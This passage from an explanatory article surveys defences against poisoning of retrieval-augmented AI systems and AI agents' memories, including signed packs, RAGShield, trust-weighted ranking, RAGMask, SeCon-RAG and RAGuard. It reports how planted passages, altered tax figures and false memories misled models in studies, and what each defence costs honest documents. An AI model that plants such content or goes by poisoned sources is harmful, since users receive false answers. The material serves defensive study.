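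A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. A valid signature shows that the document came from the key holder and that nobody has altered it since. An operator can run a similar check without help from publishers by keeping a list of approved files, with a fingerprint calculated from each file's contents. Neither check depends on wording or on agreement with other documents, so a signed manual full of part numbers passes, as does a signed correction that contradicts every older page.

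The thesis on building rules, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, tested such a list. On attacked questions, the system was right about 42% of the time without a defence and 86% with the list, and it refused none of them.

The filter treats a planted document and a genuine new amendment alike, because neither is on the list. In the test described earlier, leaving a genuine amendment off the list caused no measurable loss, because its wording could still reach the model another way. The software also builds a graph of subjects and relationships from the documents, and the filter did not check the graph's descriptions. The amendment's wording reached the model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable questions, and some planted claims got through the same way. A filter that also checked the descriptions would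 probably have kept the amendment from the model.

A valid signature doesn't show that a document is true. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), a study of small offline computers, added 150 planted passages to an update pack of 950 genuine ones and signed it with the publisher's current key. The system accepted the pack, and its score fell from 30 correct answers out of 30 to none. It gave the planted answer to 14 questions, no answer to 15 and some other answer to one.

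Signatures also help only the publishers that use them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance from national cybersecurity agencies that a signing standard for media files depends on wide adoption, and the same applies to text. A hobbyist's scan of a defunct manufacturer's manual will probably never have a signature.

Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the document collection or tracing errors back to it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four works that focus on either.

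### Checking government figures

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) addresses the case of an employee who uses a valid key to sign a false document. The system answers questions about US taxes and benefits, where one altered number can cause harm. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left a passage's embedding almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so an outlier test that uses embeddings would miss the change.

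RAGShield blocks unsigned documents on arrival. It extracts each dollar amount and percentage from the others, along with what the figure refers to, and looks up the same item in a registry of figures from other sources:

consistency = other sources that give this figure / other sources that give any figure for the item

If at least two other sources cover the item, the system labels the figure verified when its consistency is above 0.8, suspicious when it is zero, and disputed when it is anything in between. If only one other source covers the item and it disagrees, the system also labels the figure suspicious. The consensus figure is the one with the most trust behind it. The system replaces any passage containing a suspicious or disputed figure with a passage from the most trusted source that gives the consensus figure.

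The system can also check changes against a calendar. For example, the tax authority announces its annual amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. A change outside the approved period triggers an alert for a person to review.

Patil altered figures in real tax publications to make 430 attacks, and RAGShield caught all of them. A filter that used only embeddings missed 82% of them. Every altered figure had appeared in at least two passages, so the registry always had something to compare it with.

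RAGShield would delay an unscheduled correction. On 4 July 2025, a new law raised that year's standard deduction for single filers from $15,000 to $15,750. Under RAGShield's rules, the first page with the new amount would have a consistency of zero, and July is outside the approved period. The system would alert a reviewer but give the model a passage with the old amount until somebody updated the registry or the sources for the new amount outweighed those for the old one. Patil's example of an attack is a similar change, a page that raises the same deduction to $15,500.

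RAGShield blocks documents from sources without a signing key before it compares any figures, which puts a source with no reputation at a further disadvantage if it has no key. If a signed source supplies a figure that no other source gives, the system keeps it as unverified. But when the registry lacks the exact item, RAGShield compares the figure with others on the same subject, so a correct amount for an unusual filing status could look like an error.

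Patil reports that RAGShield raised no false alarms on 100 honest passages. But the passages came from Wikipedia and contained no government figures, so the checks never ran. The test therefore does not measure how often RAGShield would replace a genuine tax page.

### Counting origins instead of pages

RAGShield treats a tax authority's publication, the official notice and later guidance as independent sources, although all three repeat one decision. This works for tax amounts because the decision itself makes the figure correct, but for most other facts such repetition adds no evidence.

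A system can instead count how many separate origins its sources have. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges whether sources are independent. The model traces each source to its "evidence root", such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. Matching wording, identical figures and credit to the same earlier source suggest a shared root. A page that only summarises other outlets has no root of its own. The sources pass if they have at least two roots between them.

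Suppose that, in the retrieved set from November 2023, the six pages naming Altman draw on two origins and the three planted pages naming Cook are near-copies of one text. Counting origins instead of pages changes the totals from six for Altman, three for Cook and one for Murati to two, one and one. Altman still wins, but one more independent report naming Murati would produce a tie.

If the system requires each claim to have two origins, however, it drops the report about Murati. Waiting until the next morning might not help, because many of the new articles would trace back to OpenAI's own announcement. A company's statement about who runs it hardly needs a second source, so the rule needs an exception for sources that can settle the question. An exclusive based on one reporter's interviews would not qualify for that exception, so the system would still drop it.

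*Grading the Narrators* (2026) grades claims by their chains of transmission, adapting a method that Islamic scholars developed to assess reports about the Prophet Muhammad. A claim with a weak chain gets a higher grade when an independent chain supports it, but not when both chains share an earlier source. A system could show a claim found in only one source with its lower grade instead of deleting it. The tests confirmed that the upgrading rule works as designed, but didn't measure how many true claims stay at a low grade.

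A system can also tell the model which documents are copies, though this can weaken honest evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a finding that statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This is a small effect, at most about three percentage points for a claim the model considers 50% likely. The paper also cites research in which models recognised that sources were related but did not use that information.

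### Lower weight for untrusted sources

A system can keep a doubtful document and rank it lower. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on an AI agent's memory, which stores past conversations and other text and searches them much as RAG does. The main parts of the ranking score are:

score = *a* × similarity to the question + *b* × trust

Trust is 0.7 for memories from the user's conversations and 0 for those from web pages and other untrusted sources. If the rest of the score is equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one only when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × *b* / *a*, where *a* is the weight on similarity and *b* is the weight on trust.

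Karunanidhi planted three false memories for each of 120 questions. Their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. In a separate test without planted memories, the genuine memories that held the answers were labelled untrusted.

| Weights | Similarity lead needed | Correct under attack | Correct when genuine evidence is untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | 0 | 30% | 86% |
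| *a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.15 | 0.175 | 32% | Not tested |
| *a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.35 | 0.544 | 48% | 4% |

At the lower trust weight, the planted memories easily overcame the penalty. At the higher weight, the search retrieved the genuine evidence for none of the 120 questions, so lowering its rank had the same effect as deleting it. The model usually responded that it couldn't answer, which is better than repeating a falsehood. Karunanidhi estimates that a system in which 10% of the evidence comes from untrusted sources would lose the ability to answer about 10% of its answerable questions.

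Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted documents can occupy, without lowering their scores, but has not tested this. With such a limit, a lone genuine page could still reach the model. However, the three planted memories took three of the 15 retrieved places, so a limit of three would have admitted all of them. They would also have ranked above a less similar genuine page competing for the same places.

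The RAGMask method, from *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), lowers a document's rank by removing words from it. It hides one short stretch of text at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. If the fall is large, RAGMask discards those words and ranks the document again without them. This targets text that somebody added to make the search find the document. But if the boiler manual matches the question mainly through the fault code, RAGMask could remove the code. The paper measures usefulness by whether the search returned at least one relevant document, so its results may not show the loss of one relevant page when others remain.

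### Quarantine and human review

An operator can also hold a flagged document back until someone checks it. This preserves the document but makes it unavailable until then. None of the filter evaluations discussed so far reports how much work this would create, so the estimates here are based on an assumed five minutes per document.

Suppose a collection receives 1,000 documents a day, almost all legitimate, and a person needs about five minutes to review each one that is flagged. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of the documents, reviewing those ten takes less than an hour. At the 10.3% rate that Kumar and Sahaym measured for DRS, the reviews take about nine hours a day. At the 34% rate that Zhang and Stadie measured for their news filter, they take 28 hours, which is more than three full-time reviewers could do.

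Checking an existing collection takes longer. Reviewing the 10,098 documents flagged in the earlier million-document example would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one person.

Five minutes may also be too short. Like a model, the reviewer often can't tell from the text whether a story is true, and may have to call the company or find the original ruling. For breaking news, this check may take so long that the answer is no longer useful.

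Human review is more practical when few facts matter and a mistake would be serious. RAGShield's registry of tax publications held 199 distinct items, so one person could probably check every unscheduled change. The thesis recommends that people verify safety-critical values in building rules. Elsewhere, the operator could reserve review for flagged pages that are the only source of an answer, since the previous section's removal rule gives the most reason for caution there.

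### Answers that show the disagreement

The system can report several claims instead of choosing one. On the evening of 17 November 2023, a good answer would have been that most pages named Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but a report from that day said the board had dismissed him and Murati was replacing him. The user could then check the date or look for OpenAI's statement. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) supports this approach and argues that explaining why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than giving a single fluent answer.

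Models don't reliably give balanced answers when asked. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a general request for balance barely changed the reports. Cattan and colleagues found that having Gemini identify the kind of disagreement first helped much more. The debate in MADAM-RAG also preserved more valid answers than a single prompt.

In 2022, Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found that contradictions between sources barely affected models' confidence. Through training, they calibrated models to avoid giving a single answer when the evidence conflicted, but their results may not apply to current models.

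The model's confidence is still a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the thesis, planted documents lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. In another test, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and answers rated 5 were right 91% of the time on the clean collection and 62% on the collection with planted documents. A system that shows disagreement only when the model reports low confidence would miss many conflicts.

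Showing both sides also gives planted claims space in the answer. A user who reads that three pages name Tim Cook may start to doubt a settled fact, even if the answer adds that the pages look like copies. An evaluation that counts every mention of the attacker's answer would record a success for the attacker, as Dahal and Xiong found. If the search doesn't retrieve the minority page, the system can't show the disagreement.

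The system can also decline to answer. In the thesis's defence, the layer that refused most questions checked the sentences of an answer against the evidence they cited and withheld the answer if it could not confirm them. In the original tests it never found a contradiction, only sentences it could not confirm. With all three layers running, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of attacked questions and got 17% right. Refusing when two good sources conflict would be more reasonable than refusing whenever a checker can't confirm a sentence. Even then, a user with a broken boiler would get more help from seeing both explanations.

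### Filtering by meaning

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid unnecessary removals by having its first stage remove only documents that fail two tests. One test looks at how documents cluster. In the other, a language model extracts a document's subjects, purpose and stated relationships, then compares them with those of ten clean documents that the researchers chose by hand for each dataset.

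If each test wrongly flags 10% of honest documents and the errors are independent, removing only documents that fail both tests reduces the loss to 1%. But the loss stays at 10% if the same unusual documents fail both. A manual that looks nothing like the ten clean examples will probably fail the comparison of meaning, so it is kept only if it passes the clustering test.

The paper describes that test inconsistently. Si and colleagues write that it removes documents packed tightly around the centre of a cluster, as copies of one planted text would be. The manual would pass that test. But their formulas mark the loosely attached documents, those whose similarity to the centre is at or below a threshold. A system that followed the formulas would remove the manual.

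A lone correct document is more likely to be rejected in the second stage. The model checks whether each retrieved document fits the question, agrees with the others and matches what the model learned in training. It then answers only from the documents it rates as trustworthy. On the evening of Altman's dismissal, the report naming Murati fitted the question but conflicted with most of the other pages and with what any model had learned before that day.

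With nothing planted, SeCon-RAG beat the undefended system in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, averaging 87% correct against 75%. At the highest planting rate, it still answered 64% to 96% of questions correctly, so, like TrustRAG, it must have relied heavily on the model's own knowledge. Its gains are therefore weak evidence about questions a model can't answer from memory. Si and colleagues did not report a separate test of lone correct documents.

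### Leaving out one document at a time

In *RAGuard*, Kumar and colleagues compare the model's answer from all the retrieved documents with its answers when each one is missing. Each document gets a score:

score = (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × max(0, *u*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and *u* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is removed. The filter discards the document with the highest score. With five documents, the model has to run six times per question.

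Suppose the model uses the boiler manual to explain the fault code, and without the manual it guesses that the water pressure is low. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.3, the manual scores 0.7, even if removing it makes the model much less certain. Removing a page of general advice doesn't change the answer, so that page scores 0, and the filter is most likely to remove the manual.

The uncertainty term gives a document no credit for making the model more certain, because max(0, *u*) turns every negative value into zero. Removing a helpful document tends to make the model less certain, so letting the term go below zero might protect the manual, though it would also help a persuasive planted page.

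The filter is likely to discard a lone correction if the model follows it, because removing the correction then changes the answer. If the model repeats the old fact instead, removing the correction changes nothing, and the filter keeps it. Two honest reports of the same change would protect each other, since removing either one alone would leave the answer the same. Two planted pages can protect each other in the same way, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

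The evidence for the filter is also limited. It reduced the attack success rate to zero in every test, but the researchers used their own planted texts, which had succeeded on only 3% to 10% of questions against the embedding-based search without the filter.

### How the methods compare

In the table, "untested" means that none of the works discussed here measured it.

| Method | Signal | Protection measured | Honest documents at risk | Evidence on those documents |
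|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and approved lists | Who supplied the document | Accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 86% | Unsigned pages, unlisted amendments | One 20-question test, undermined by a leak |
| RAGShield | Agreement between trusted sources, and approved periods | Caught all 430 altered figures | Unscheduled changes, sources without a key | Untested |
| Counting origins | Where the evidence began | Untested as a defence | Stories with one origin | Untested |
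| Lower weight | Trust in the source | Accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 48% | Anything from an untrusted source | Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% in an agent's memory |
| Limit on untrusted places | Trust in the source | Untested | Pages that rank below planted ones | Untested |
| RAGMask | Words that explain the match with the question | Lower attack success on two collections | Pages that match through one rare term | Untested |
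| Quarantine and review | A person's judgement | Untested | Urgent documents, through delay | Untested |
| Showing disagreement | Conflicting claims | Untested against planting, except for MADAM-RAG | Pages the search misses | Tested on ambiguous and contested questions, but not on lone rare or new documents |
| Declining to answer | Whether cited evidence confirms the answer | No successful attacks with all three layers | Most documents, because their answers never appear | Withheld 73% of answers on a clean collection |
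| SeCon-RAG | Clustering, meaning, and conflict with other documents or the model's knowledge | Attack success fell from 64–98% to 0–11% at the highest planting rate | Corrections, facts the model doesn't know | Untested |
| RAGuard | Change in the answer without the document | Attack success fell from 3–10% to 0% | The only page that determines the answer | Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but did not measure it separately |
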